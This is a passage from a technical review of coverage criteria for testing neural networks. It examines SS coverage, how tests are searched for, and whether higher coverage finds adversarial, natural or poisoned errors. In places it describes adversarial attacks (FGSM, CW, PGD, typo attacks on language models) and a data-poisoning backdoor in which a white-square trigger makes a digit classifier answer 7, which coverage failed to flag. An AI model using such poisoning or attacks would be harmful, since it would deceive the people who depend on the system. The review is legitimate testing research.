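Between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), only p changes sign in the first hidden layer, while s₁ and s₃ change sign in the second. These inputs therefore cover the neuron pairs (p, s₁) and (p, s₃). The input (0, 1) differs from each of the other inputs in the signs of at least two first-layer neurons, so it covers no more pairs. SS coverage is 2 out of 9 pairs, or 22%.

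How zero is treated affects which pairs are covered. At (0.1, 0) the sum of q is exactly zero. If zero counted as negative, (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) would differ in both p and q, so they would cover no pair. But (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) would then differ only in r, so they would cover r with s₂ and r with s₃. The score would still be 22%, but the two covered pairs would be different.

Eight inputs are enough for full SS coverage here: (0.1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0.5), (1, 3), (1, −0.8), (−1, 1), (−1, −0.05) and (−1, −0.5). For instance, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.8) differ only in the sign of q, and they flip both s₁ and s₃.

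### How the criteria relate to each other

Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if any suite that reaches 100% on the stronger also reaches 100% on the weaker. By this definition, neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is weaker than SS coverage. Suppose a suite covers every SS pair. For any hidden neuron that is the decision in some pair, the two inputs that cover the pair give the neuron opposite signs. One sign must be +1, so one of the inputs activates the neuron.

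A neuron in the first hidden layer has only raw inputs before it, and these have no sign. The argument still covers this neuron because it is a condition in other pairs, and conditions must also change sign. Full neuron coverage does not imply full SS coverage, since the toy network had 100% neuron coverage but only 22% SS coverage. The proof also does not apply to neuron coverage with a higher threshold or to incomplete SS coverage, so a suite with 87% SS coverage could still leave some neurons inactive.

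Sun and colleagues also prove that the boundary, multisection and top-k criteria from DeepGauge are weaker than some of the value-based criteria, "for a suitable function g". To imitate boundary coverage, for example, g can require the decision neuron to exceed its highest training value. The result is modest because g can be almost any condition, so the user is in effect writing the other criterion into it. With the g that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments, which requires a value to double or grow fivefold, a test suite can reach full SV or VV coverage without pushing any neuron past its training range.

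Safety coverage, which Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska proposed in 2018, is at the far end of the hierarchy. They divided the input space into small boxes and required one test in each. If the boxes are small enough, this can find every adversarial example, but the number of tests is enormous. In the journal version, Sun and colleagues restate the criterion as requiring one test for each activation pattern, which is the full list of signs of the hidden neurons for an input. They compare it to path coverage, which requires tests to follow every possible route through a program.

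The toy network has 64 conceivable patterns, of which 13 occur, one of them only at the input (0, 0). Safety coverage therefore needs 13 inputs, while eight are enough for SS. The smallest network that Sun and colleagues tested has 152 hidden neurons and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ conceivable patterns. Even if only a tiny fraction occur, no one could test them all.

SS coverage depends only on signs, so a suite with an input for every activation pattern covers every pair that can be covered. Sun and colleagues conclude that SS coverage is weaker than safety coverage, but strictly this follows only if every pair can be covered. If one pair is impossible, SS coverage can never reach 100%, while safety coverage still can. Restating safety coverage in terms of patterns also loses the guarantee that small boxes provided, because two inputs with the same pattern can receive different labels.

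### Does the condition change the decision on its own?

According to Sun and colleagues, SS coverage provides evidence that the condition's sign change "independently affects" the sign of the decision. Their example is the pair p and s₁ with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The sum of s₁ is 2p − 7q + r, and it falls from 0.8 to −14. They do not break this fall down, but the published weights make it easy to do:

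| Part of the sum | At (0.1, 0) | At (0, −1) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2p | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −7q | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | −14 | −14.8 |

Neuron p, which is supposed to have caused the flip, accounts for 0.8 of the fall. The other 14 comes from q, whose output rose from 0 to 2 without a change of sign. If p alone had changed, the sum would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive, and s₁ would not have flipped. If q alone had changed, the sum would have dropped to −13.2. The change in q therefore caused the flip, yet the inputs cover the pair p and s₁. The 2018 paper and its journal version both give this example with the same numbers.

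The illustration of SV coverage has the same flaw. When the input changes from (0, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), p switches on and the sum of s₂ falls from 12 to 2.1, which Sun and colleagues present as a significant change. But p has a positive weight of 3 in that sum, so switching it on raised the sum by 0.9. The fall came from q, whose output shrank from 2 to 0.2, lowering the sum by 10.8.

This problem does not arise in Boolean MC/DC, because fixing the truth values of the other conditions fixes everything else the decision depends on. In the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), for example, b may change from 1 to 50 between two tests without affecting the result, since b = 0 is false in both. A neuron, however, receives numbers from the previous layer. If another neuron in that layer is inactive on both inputs, its output stays at zero and cannot interfere. If it is active on both, the SS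 criterion allows its output to change by any amount, and that change can interfere.

This weakens the analogy with MC/DC, which can expose a programming mistake that leaves a condition with no influence on its decision, because no two tests can show an independent effect that does not exist. If the weight from p to s₁ were 0.001 instead of 2, p would hardly affect s₁. But the sum would go from 0.0004 to −14 on the same two inputs, and they would still cover the pair.

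Some input pairs do demonstrate independence. Changing the input from (0.15, −0.05) to (0, −0.05) switches p off while q stays at exactly 0.1 and r stays at zero, and the sum of s₁ goes from 0.4 to −0.7, so p flips s₁ by itself. SS coverage treats this pair and the published one as equally good. It shows only that a condition and a decision switched together while no other neuron in the condition's layer switched.

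In a footnote to the 2018 version, Sun and colleagues say they chose the inputs in their examples for easy arithmetic and that their search algorithms find much better pairs. Inputs closer together should affect the other neurons less, but how much this helps depends on how the algorithms search.

### Finding tests by linear programming

Random inputs rarely switch one chosen neuron in a layer without switching others, so Sun and colleagues search for suitable inputs systematically. Their main method is linear programming, an efficient way to minimize or maximize a linear expression under linear constraints. A ReLU network is not linear as a whole, but once the sign of each neuron's sum is fixed, each neuron outputs either its sum or zero, and the remaining arithmetic is linear.

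To cover a pair for SS, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Take a correctly labelled image x₁ and record the sign of every neuron.
2. Write constraints that keep those signs the same for a new input x₂ in all layers up to and including the condition's layer, except that the condition neuron must have the opposite sign.
3. Add a constraint that the decision neuron must also have the opposite sign, and leave all later neurons unconstrained.
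4. Find the x₂ that meets the constraints with the smallest possible change to x₁, measured by the largest change to any single pixel.
5. If no such x₂ exists, start again from another image. In the 2018 experiments, the algorithm drew up to 40 images for each pair.

In the toy network, we can do this by hand for p and s₁, starting from (0.1, 0). The new input must satisfy 4x + y < 0 to switch p off, −2y ≥ 0 to keep q's sign, and −x + y < 0 to keep r's sign. With p and r inactive, s₁'s sum is 14y, so y must also be negative. The closest solution lies just beyond (0.02, −0.08), which changes each coordinate by 0.08. The published input (0, −1) changes y by 1.

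The closer input is much better, but it doesn't restore independence. The sum of s₁ now falls by 1.92, from 0.8 to about −1.12. p accounts for 0.8 of this fall and q for 1.12, so q is again the only reason the sum drops below zero. No search from (0.1, 0) could avoid this, because q is zero there and s₁ cannot become negative until q rises. A stricter criterion could limit how far the other neurons' outputs may move, and a linear programme could include those limits as constraints, but fewer pairs would then have a solution.

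In the journal version, Sun and colleagues claim that the method returns a pair of inputs whenever one exists. They were more careful in 2018, when they noted that the programme fixes the signs in all earlier layers, which SS coverage does not require. The search would therefore miss a suitable x₂ with a different sign pattern in those layers. If a neuron pair remains uncovered, it may be impossible to cover, or the search may have missed a solution. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows that deciding whether any tests can meet a requirement from the general class that includes SS is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

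Concolic testing alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving equations for new ones. The version for networks runs the existing tests and finds the requirement that one of them comes closest to meeting. For SS, it takes a decision neuron and picks the condition neuron whose sum, scaled for typical values in that layer, is nearest to zero, because that neuron needs the smallest change to switch. It then solves the linear programme for a new input, adds that input to the suite if it is close enough to a labelled image, and repeats.

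### What the digit networks showed

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network had three to five hidden layers of roughly 20 to 100 neurons and was at least 97% accurate. They counted pairs between hidden layers and pairs from the last hidden layer to the ten output neurons, but excluded the very numerous pairs that begin at a pixel.

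| Neurons in each hidden layer | Neuron pairs | SS coverage | Test pairs that were adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67, 22, 63 | 3,490 | 99.7% | 18.9% |
| 87, 33, 62 | 5,537 | 100% | 12.0% |
| 97, 83, 32 | 11,027 | 100% | 9.4% |
| 78, 62, 73, 47 | 13,263 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| 59, 94, 56, 45 | 13,780 | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| 72, 61, 70, 77 | 14,822 | 99.4% | 7.1% |
| 49, 61, 90, 21, 48 | 11,857 | 89.1% | 11.4% |
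| 33, 95, 67, 43, 76 | 16,409 | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| 65, 99, 87, 23, 31 | 18,072 | 98.4% | 7.1% |
| 76, 55, 74, 98, 75 | 23,602 | 86.7% | 5.8% |

Coverage fell below 90% only in networks with five hidden layers. Pairs deeper in a network were harder to cover, which is consistent with the method because each additional layer adds signs that the linear programme must preserve. Most of the adversarial examples came from tests aimed at the middle layers.

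The other criteria reached at least 93.9% coverage on every network. Between 5.0% and 15.8% of test pairs were adversarial for VS, 2.4% to 6.7% for SV and 4.5% to 21.1% for VV. To save time, however, Sun and colleagues did not specify the condition's value function for VS and VV, so these runs did not check whether the condition's value had changed significantly.

An adversarial test pair here means two nearby images that receive different labels. In the 2018 version, Sun and colleagues say that they set a high limit on the distance between the images and examined the distances afterwards. Their plot for three of the networks includes changes of up to about 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is easy to see, so the percentages are not rates of imperceptible failures.

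Random testing fared much worse. Sun and colleagues picked one image for each network and generated 100,000 random variants, with no pixel changed by more than 0.1. They found adversarial examples for only one of the ten networks. This supports using a directed search, but it does not show how much SS coverage contributed, because the linear programmes also started from many images, had a looser limit on distance and always looked for the nearest input that would switch the chosen neurons.

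The concolic experiments gave very different results for SS coverage. On a digit network, Sun and colleagues found that only 0.02% of the tests generated for SS were adversarial, compared with 13.93% of those generated for neuron coverage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 0.36% and 0.79%. The two studies used different networks, choices of neuron pairs and distance limits, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that the share of adversarial examples depends heavily on how the search works and much less on the coverage criterion.

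Sun and colleagues propose using high coverage together with a low share of adversarial examples as a sign that a network is robust. They also look at how far the adversarial images lie from the originals. In the 2018 version of their paper, they treat larger distances as a sign of robustness, but in the journal version they associate robustness with small distances. The earlier statement must be right, since a robust network should take a larger change to fool.

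### The cost of testing pairs

The number of neuron pairs is the sum, over adjacent layers, of the product of their sizes. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples this number, and two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs. SS coverage requires separate evidence for nearly every neuron pair. The SS suite contained 3,478 test pairs for the smallest digit network and 20,459 for the largest.

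The 2018 counterparts of VS and VV needed only 95 pairs of inputs for the smallest network and about 300 for the largest. They require only a change across the condition layer as a whole, so one pair covers a decision neuron and all its conditions at once. This saves a great deal of work, but it drops the requirement for separate evidence for each condition, which is what makes MC/DC demanding.

Solving a single linear programme on a MacBook took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds for the three small networks that Sun and colleagues timed, and the number of variables and constraints grew steadily with depth. At that rate, solving one programme for each of the 23,602 pairs in the largest network would take between three and six and a half hours, and longer where the search needs several starting images.

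To reduce the number, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron. The suite for the largest network shrank from 20,459 test pairs to 2,806, with similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples. The shortcut is sensible because conditions with large weights usually have more influence, but Boolean MC/DC requires tests for every condition, including those that rarely matter.

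The concolic tool ran on a 24-core machine with a 12-hour limit, but Sun and colleagues still tested only a subset of the neurons for SS coverage. They also tried minimizing the number of changed pixels instead of the largest change to any pixel. This requires a different kind of optimization, which took too much computation for them to report any SS results.

### Gradient search on larger networks

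For networks with millions of neurons, or with smooth activation functions such as tanh, Sun and colleagues replace the linear programme with a gradient search. The search starts from a real image x₁ and creates x₂ with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an adversarial attack that shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. If the two images meet the criterion, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm moves x₂ back towards x₁ if too many other neurons have changed sign, and further away if not. It adjusts the step size as it goes and stops after a fixed number of steps. The method is fast, but it can only find inputs along its path.

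On a CIFAR-10 network, the search reached more than 90% SS coverage, and on average 84.36% of the tests were adversarial, more than four times the highest share for the digit networks. It is hard to attribute this figure to SS coverage because the search begins with an algorithm designed to produce adversarial examples. A fair comparison would run FGSM alone from the same images, but Sun and colleagues do not report one for this network. They observed that tests aimed at deeper layers found adversarial examples with smaller changes to the image.

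The largest network they tested was VGG16, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They could not cover all its pairs, so they sampled 2,000. Each decision was a single neuron, but each condition was an arbitrary set of neurons containing up to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of a layer. With these limits, 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% of the tests, respectively, were adversarial. Smaller sets led to adversarial images with smaller changes, although about half of the pixels changed in every image. Because the neurons in a set were connected only by the sampling, it is hard to say what feature such a condition represents.

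They also ran SV coverage on VGG16 with a value function that required the decision neuron to exceed its training range, as in boundary coverage. Of these tests, 22.7% were adversarial, but the images had changed by 3.49 on average, compared with less than about 0.25 in the SS runs. Pushing a neuron beyond its training range evidently takes a large change to the input.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

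Sun and colleagues used SS coverage to compare two convolutional networks for recognizing digits, in which each neuron responds to a small patch of the previous layer. One network had 14,208 hidden neurons and the other had 1,536. For the feature maps they examined, SS coverage was 99.7% in the larger network and 100% in the smaller. About 1.5% of the tests generated for the larger network were adversarial, compared with about 7% for the smaller, and separate FGSM attacks also fooled the smaller network more often. The generated tests therefore showed which network was harder to fool, even though SS coverage was nearly the same for both.

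Sun and colleagues recognized that finding adversarial examples is a poor test of whether a suite exercises everything a network should do, so they measured how coverage changes with the variety of ordinary images. For each of the ten digit-recognition networks, they started with all the validation images of the digit 0, then added those of 1, then 2, and so on up to 9. If a criterion reflects how much of the task the tests exercise, its score should rise steadily as they add digits.

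Neuron coverage failed this test badly, exceeding 90% on images of zeros alone. Multisection coverage with two sections per neuron also failed. SS coverage rose roughly linearly, and its plotted values stay below about 30% even with all ten digits. This is the paper's best evidence that SS coverage measures something neuron coverage doesn't.

However, each new digit also added about a thousand images. SS coverage uses pairs of inputs, and the number of possible pairs grew from about half a million to about 50 million over the experiment. Adding more images of zeros might also have raised the score. Comparing 1,000 zeros with 1,000 images spread evenly over the ten digits would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

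## Do test suites with higher coverage find more faults?

Developers want varied tests because variety ought to expose more faults. A neural network has no faulty line of code to find, so researchers count the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. Those wrong answers have different origins:

- Adversarial examples come from attack algorithms. Most studies use them, because an attack can produce thousands without anyone labelling new images.
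- Natural misclassifications are mistakes on inputs that nobody has altered. Among the networks that Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) examined in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, one misread 1.3% of ordinary handwritten digits and another misread 35% of ordinary photographs.
- Poisoned behaviour results from tampering with the training data. The network works normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a white square in one corner, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

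A coverage criterion might be sensitive to one of these but not to the others. Attacks also sometimes fail, so an altered image does not always reveal an error. Chen and colleagues therefore count altered inputs separately from inputs that the network gets wrong, whether altered or natural.

### Where a network's errors lie

A test cannot reveal a mistake in a line of code it never runs. Coverage would help in the same way for neural networks if their errors were concentrated in the parts the tests had not yet reached.

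Test suites with higher coverage need not find more faults, as the toy network shows. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for three classes. For the input (0.24, 1), the scores are 4.68, 2.08 and 4.88, so the network predicts class 3. For (0.26, 1), they are 4.82, 2.42 and 4.62, so it predicts class 1. If both inputs belong to class 3, the network misclassifies (0.26, 1). But both inputs activate the same five neurons, and every neuron has the same sign on both. Adding (0.26, 1) to a suite that contains (0.24, 1) therefore raises neither neuron coverage at a threshold of zero nor SS coverage. A very fine multisection count might increase, but it would increase just as readily for a similar change that left the prediction correct.

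Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that this is generally the case. They say that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, even when the divisions are fine, while the available natural samples are very sparse. A search for adversarial examples could then succeed from almost any starting image, whichever neurons that image activated. They conclude that the faults reported for high-coverage testing were more likely found because of the adversarial search than because of the coverage.

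Earlier results fit this explanation. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it, and the gradient search for SS coverage began with an adversarial attack. But Li and colleagues called their evidence a "preliminary exploration" and presented it in a short paper. Testing the argument requires experiments that separate coverage from the other effects of adding adversarial images to a suite.

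### Any new input can raise coverage

In the DeepGauge experiments, Ma and colleagues never checked whether extra ordinary images would raise coverage as much as adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues ran that check on ResNet-20, a classifier of small colour photographs, using k-multisection coverage:

| Test suite | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 ordinary photographs | 58.5% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary photographs | 64.5% |
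| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial photographs from the CW attack | 63.8% |

The ordinary photographs raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones. For this network and criterion, the size of the suite was enough to explain the whole increase.

One remedy is to replace images instead of adding them. Usman and colleagues did this using DNNCov, a tool they built to compute 14 settings of the coverage criteria on the same network, including the four derived from MC/DC. They started with 1,000 clean digits and replaced up to 100 of them with adversarial ones. In a separate experiment, they swapped in up to 100 poisoned digits. They had put a white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, which taught a network to read any digit with that square as a 7. The network was 98.6% accurate on clean test images and 10.4% accurate on images with the square, about what it would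 score by answering 7 every time.

Other suites each contained 800 clean digits, drawn from one class, two classes and so on up to ten. The table shows the results for each setting in the three experiments.

| Setting | More classes | More adversarial digits | More poisoned digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | stays at 100% | no clear change | stays at 100% |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.2 and t = 0.75 | rises | no clear change | no clear change |
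| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | rises | rises | falls |
| k-multisection, k = 10 and k = 1,000 | rises | rises | rises |
| Neuron boundary, strong activation | rises | rises | rises |
| Top-k, k = 10 | rises | rises | falls |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | rises | rises | rises |
| SS | stays at 0% | rises | stays at 0% |
| SV | stays at 0% | rises | falls |
| VS | rises | rises | falls |
| VV | rises | no clear change | stays at 100% |

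Coverage rose with adversarial digits in ten of the 14 settings, but with poisoned digits in only five. The poisoned digits lowered the network's accuracy on the suite from 98.5% to 89.6%, yet coverage did not rise in any of the neuron coverage or MC/DC settings. A developer who relied on SS coverage, one of the MC/DC criteria, would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

We can learn little from these directions about the size of the effects, because Usman and colleagues rescaled each setting's results by its own largest change. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point can look as large as a rise of 50 points. The adversarial digits were also generated using FGSM with a limit of 0.30, which allows plainly visible changes. SS coverage was zero on the clean digits and above zero when the suite included 100 adversarial digits. SS coverage may be responding to errors, or only to heavily altered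 images.

### Separating errors from novelty

Deciding between those explanations requires altered inputs that the network still handles correctly. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) included such inputs in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of language models built on the transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots. They tested small and medium-sized models from 2018 to 2023, including BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

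Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the usual definition of a neuron's output needs adapting. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of each attention module and feed-forward module, the two main components of a transformer layer, and averaged each output over all the tokens in the text. They then built three sets of 5,000 texts:

- original texts that the model classified correctly
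- noisy versions, with small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer unchanged
- adversarial versions, with changes of a similar kind that made the answer wrong

In their example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question leaves the model's answer correct, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" makes it wrong. Comparing the noisy and adversarial sets isolates the effect of the model's errors, because both sets add the same number of altered texts.

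Both sets raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models like BERT that have only an encoder (the part that reads text), boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with noisy texts and 19.8 points with adversarial ones. In models that also have a decoder (the part that writes text), it rose by 20.8 points with noisy texts and 19.9 points with adversarial ones. Almost all of the increase came from adding new, altered texts to the suite.

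Ren and colleagues summarize the extra coverage from errors as 0.32%, but their text also gives 0.28%. Across the 33 comparisons in their results table (11 settings for each of three model types), noisy texts added an average of 4.6 percentage points and adversarial texts 4.8, a difference of 0.23 points. All three estimates of the difference are tiny, so the choice between them hardly matters.

The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons. It was sizeable in one case, where neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder-only models rose by 1.9 points with noise and 4.1 points with adversarial texts. So some criteria respond to errors, but too weakly for a developer to infer from a rise in coverage that the new tests contain errors.

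Ren and colleagues left SS coverage out of this comparison because of the computation it requires. Every pair of inputs, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 texts, must be checked against pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiment for the same reason. The criterion closest to MC/DC therefore has the least independent evidence behind it, and none of these studies compared how it responds to errors and to harmless noise.

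### Coverage and the share of errors in a suite

Coverage can help a developer choose between two suites of the same size if the suite with higher coverage tends to contain more errors. Chen and colleagues tested this with nine networks that recognized digits, photographs or spoken words, or steered a car. For each network and attack, they assembled 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, with a random mix of natural and attacked inputs in each suite. They then calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of attacked inputs. A correlation of 1 means that suites with more attacked inputs always had higher coverage, −1 means they always had lower coverage, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

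Seven types of attack, each applied to the networks it suited, gave 29 combinations. Chen and colleagues describe a correlation of at least 0.4 as moderate.

| Criterion | Combinations with a correlation of at least 0.4 | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 0 of 29 | 0.34 | −0.86 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 1 of 29 | 0.58 | −0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 2 of 29 | 0.53 | −0.98 |
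| Neuron boundary | 3 of 29 | 0.79 | −0.67 |
| Strong neuron activation | 5 of 29 | 0.81 | −0.65 |

Neuron coverage never reached even a moderate positive correlation. The −0.99 for multisection coverage came from the steering network Chauffeur, where suites with more altered images almost always had lower coverage. The attacks on Chauffeur covered parts of the road image or changed its lighting. They probably made the network respond more similarly to different images, so that its neurons used less of their range.

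Chen and colleagues attribute the generally weak results to adversarial inputs occupying largely the same regions as natural ones, much as Li and colleagues had argued. Chen and colleagues also correlated coverage with the share of inputs that the network got wrong, including in suites of only natural inputs. The structural criteria generally showed no moderate positive correlation there either. This matters for certification because errors on natural inputs are closer than adversarial inputs to what an aircraft system would meet in ordinary service.

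Strong activation coverage did best, which suggests that unusually high neuron outputs are a useful warning sign, but its performance varied with the attack. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for FGSM but only 0.14 for CW. Unlike CW, FGSM does not try to keep its changes small, so its images tend to differ more from the originals and push more neurons beyond the range seen in training. The criterion is a better sign of large changes than of errors.

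Chen and colleagues also tested surprise coverage, which measures how much the network's activity on a test differs from its activity on the training data, without considering neurons individually. The better of its two versions reached a moderate or stronger correlation in 13 of the 29 combinations, with values as high as 0.99. But the user must set an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs. Lowering that limit enough to cut off the most surprising tenth of the test inputs reduced the correlation from 0.91 to 0.08 for the digit network under FGSM, and from 0.71 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. A developer would need a rule for setting the limit, and Chen and colleagues found none.

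### Raising coverage on purpose

Random mixtures do not show what happens when a tester deliberately aims for high coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, investigated this by adding a coverage term to two attacks. One was CW. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit. With the extra term, CW minimizes

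α × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σ D(outputs of a layer, uniform)

Here x is the original image and δ is the change to it. L is small when the changed image fools the network, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. D measures how unequal a layer's outputs are, and the sum runs over the layers that the user targets. The weights α and λ balance the goals. Making a layer's outputs more equal tends to activate inactive neurons, which raises neuron coverage.

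Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 suites for eight networks, of which four read digits, two classify small photographs and two steer a car. Every suite had 100 images, so size could not influence the comparison. Across the eight networks, the term raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by an average of 17% relative to the original images, but in one steering network, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

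One study treated the share of images that fooled the network as the share of defects found, and correlated it with neuron coverage at four thresholds. Across eight networks and two attacks, this gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from the same digit network under the same attack, and 33 were negative.

From this, Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that increasing neuron coverage is likely to harm defect detection. The correlations rule out a reliable benefit from neuron coverage, but they do not establish that it reliably does harm. Most of them were weak, and seven of the eight averages across networks lay within 0.1 of zero. One photograph classifier, ResNet56, had correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 in five of its eight results.

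The attacks' success rate fell as the coverage term gained weight, from 65% with λ = 0 to 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. Part of this fall probably comes from the design. The search has to satisfy several goals at once, and a heavier coverage term reduces the relative weight of fooling the network. Any additional goal, even one unrelated to coverage, might have had a similar effect. Still, the result suggests that building coverage into the goal of a search can make its attacks less successful. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim correlation, not causation, and do not say that neuron coverage is useless.

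### Realistic images and balanced answers

Errors are less useful to a developer if the images that cause them could never occur. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore measured how natural the test images looked, using two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the new images with those of the originals, and a lower distance means more natural images. The researchers left out the digit networks because these scores suit only photographs.

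Only one of 64 results showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images, and in 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. The pattern was clearer for the Fréchet distance, which is larger for less natural images and rose with neuron coverage in 24 of 32 results. In one pair of suites, coverage rose from 29% to 33% while the distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the images were visibly noisier.

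The same analysis also found no strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection in suites from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a tool that alters driving photographs to raise neuron coverage. Many of the driving scenes had become completely white but kept their original steering labels. Neither a network nor a human driver could tell the correct steering angle from a white image, so a wrong answer on one is not evidence of a defect in the network.

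Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether the network's answers remained spread over the classes. They measured the entropy of the answers on a scale from 0, where the network always gives the same answer, to 1, where every class is equally common. Of the 64 correlations between this measure and neuron coverage, 39 were positive (three strongly, most weakly) and 21 were negative. These results do not support their interpretation that higher coverage biases the answers, because most of the correlations were positive.

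A separate demonstration is better evidence for this. The researchers altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as "8". Unaltered images of an 8 already activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making any image look more like an 8 can raise coverage. This is only one test suite, but it shows how a tester could reach high coverage while testing fewer kinds of answer.

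Neuron coverage also doesn't measure combinations of features, as in the example of the clown's face. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' driving example, one photograph of a vehicle and a stop sign covers the neurons for both, so the tester has no reason to add photographs with only a vehicle, only a sign or neither.

### Coverage as a filter for new tests

Ren and colleagues used coverage only to choose which texts to change again after they had failed to fool the model, so raising coverage did not conflict with finding errors. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If a new text fooled the model, they saved it as an adversarial example. If it did not but raised coverage, they put it back in the queue for further changes.

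| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The paper gives two figures for the benefit of guidance, 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. The counts support the abstract's figure. The three criteria together produced 456 more adversarial texts than random changes did, a gain of 4.56 percentage points and a relative increase of 29%. The 3.35% figure matches none of the results.

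Neuron coverage alone added 15 texts, less than the expected variation between two runs of the same method. The gains from the boundary criteria are too large to dismiss as such variation. On translation and summarization, all three criteria together also damaged the output more than random changes did. The BLEU score, which measures how closely a text matches a reference version, fell by 10.7%, compared with 7.1% for random changes. The run with all three criteria took over two hours.

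This is the most favourable result for coverage as a way of finding faults, but repeated changes to the same texts could also explain it. Ren and colleagues describe the unguided method as random changes to the initial texts. The guided method put some altered texts back in the queue, where they could be changed again and end up further from the originals. More changes give more chances to fool the model, whatever the reason for keeping the text. Using all three criteria would also keep more texts than using one, which is consistent with the larger gain. A fairer baseline would put the same number of randomly chosen texts back in the queue. If the guided method still found more errors, the difference could be attributed to coverage.

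### The effect of the threshold

Even with the suites and the errors fixed, the correlation between neuron coverage and defects can depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. For the digit network that gave Harel-Canada and colleagues their two strong positive correlations, the same suites under the CW attack produced a correlation of −0.67 at a threshold of 0, 0.76 at 0.2, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.75. Depending on the threshold, a developer would conclude that higher coverage goes with fewer defects, goes with more defects or has little relation to them.

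Saturation causes part of the problem, because once coverage reaches 100%, more tests cannot raise it. On BERT, the original texts alone brought neuron coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and to 99.9% at 0.5. At 0.75 it was 83%, and adversarial texts raised it to 85–86%. Usman and colleagues found that neuron coverage and top-k coverage of LeNet-5 also reached their maximum with about 10% of the test set of ordinary digits, while multisection and boundary coverage kept rising as they added images.

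A higher threshold avoids saturation but does not make neuron coverage a reliable sign of errors. In DNNCov's results for adversarial digits, coverage rose at a threshold of 0.5 but not clearly at 0.75. A developer could try several thresholds and report the most favorable result, so any requirement based on neuron coverage would have to fix the threshold in advance. None of these studies gives a rule for choosing it.

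### What coverage does track

The evidence that coverage reflects the variety of a test suite is much better. In the SS experiment with digits, coverage could have risen because the suite contained more kinds of digit or simply because it contained more images. Usman and colleagues removed that doubt by keeping every suite at 800 images, and 11 of their 14 settings still scored highest on the suite with all ten digits. The network's accuracy stayed between 95% and 98% on every suite, so it could not be used to identify the suites with only one or two kinds of digit. SS coverage was one of the three exceptions, at 0% even with all ten digits. Their software computed it for whole feature maps (groups of neurons) instead of single neurons, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, but it weakens the case for SS coverage as a measure of variety.

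Ren and colleagues obtained similar results for language models. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose at each step in 30 of 33 settings. For BERT, doubling the number of texts in one class raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 59% to 68%. Coverage reached 83% when the same total came from two classes, so the new class added more than the extra texts did.

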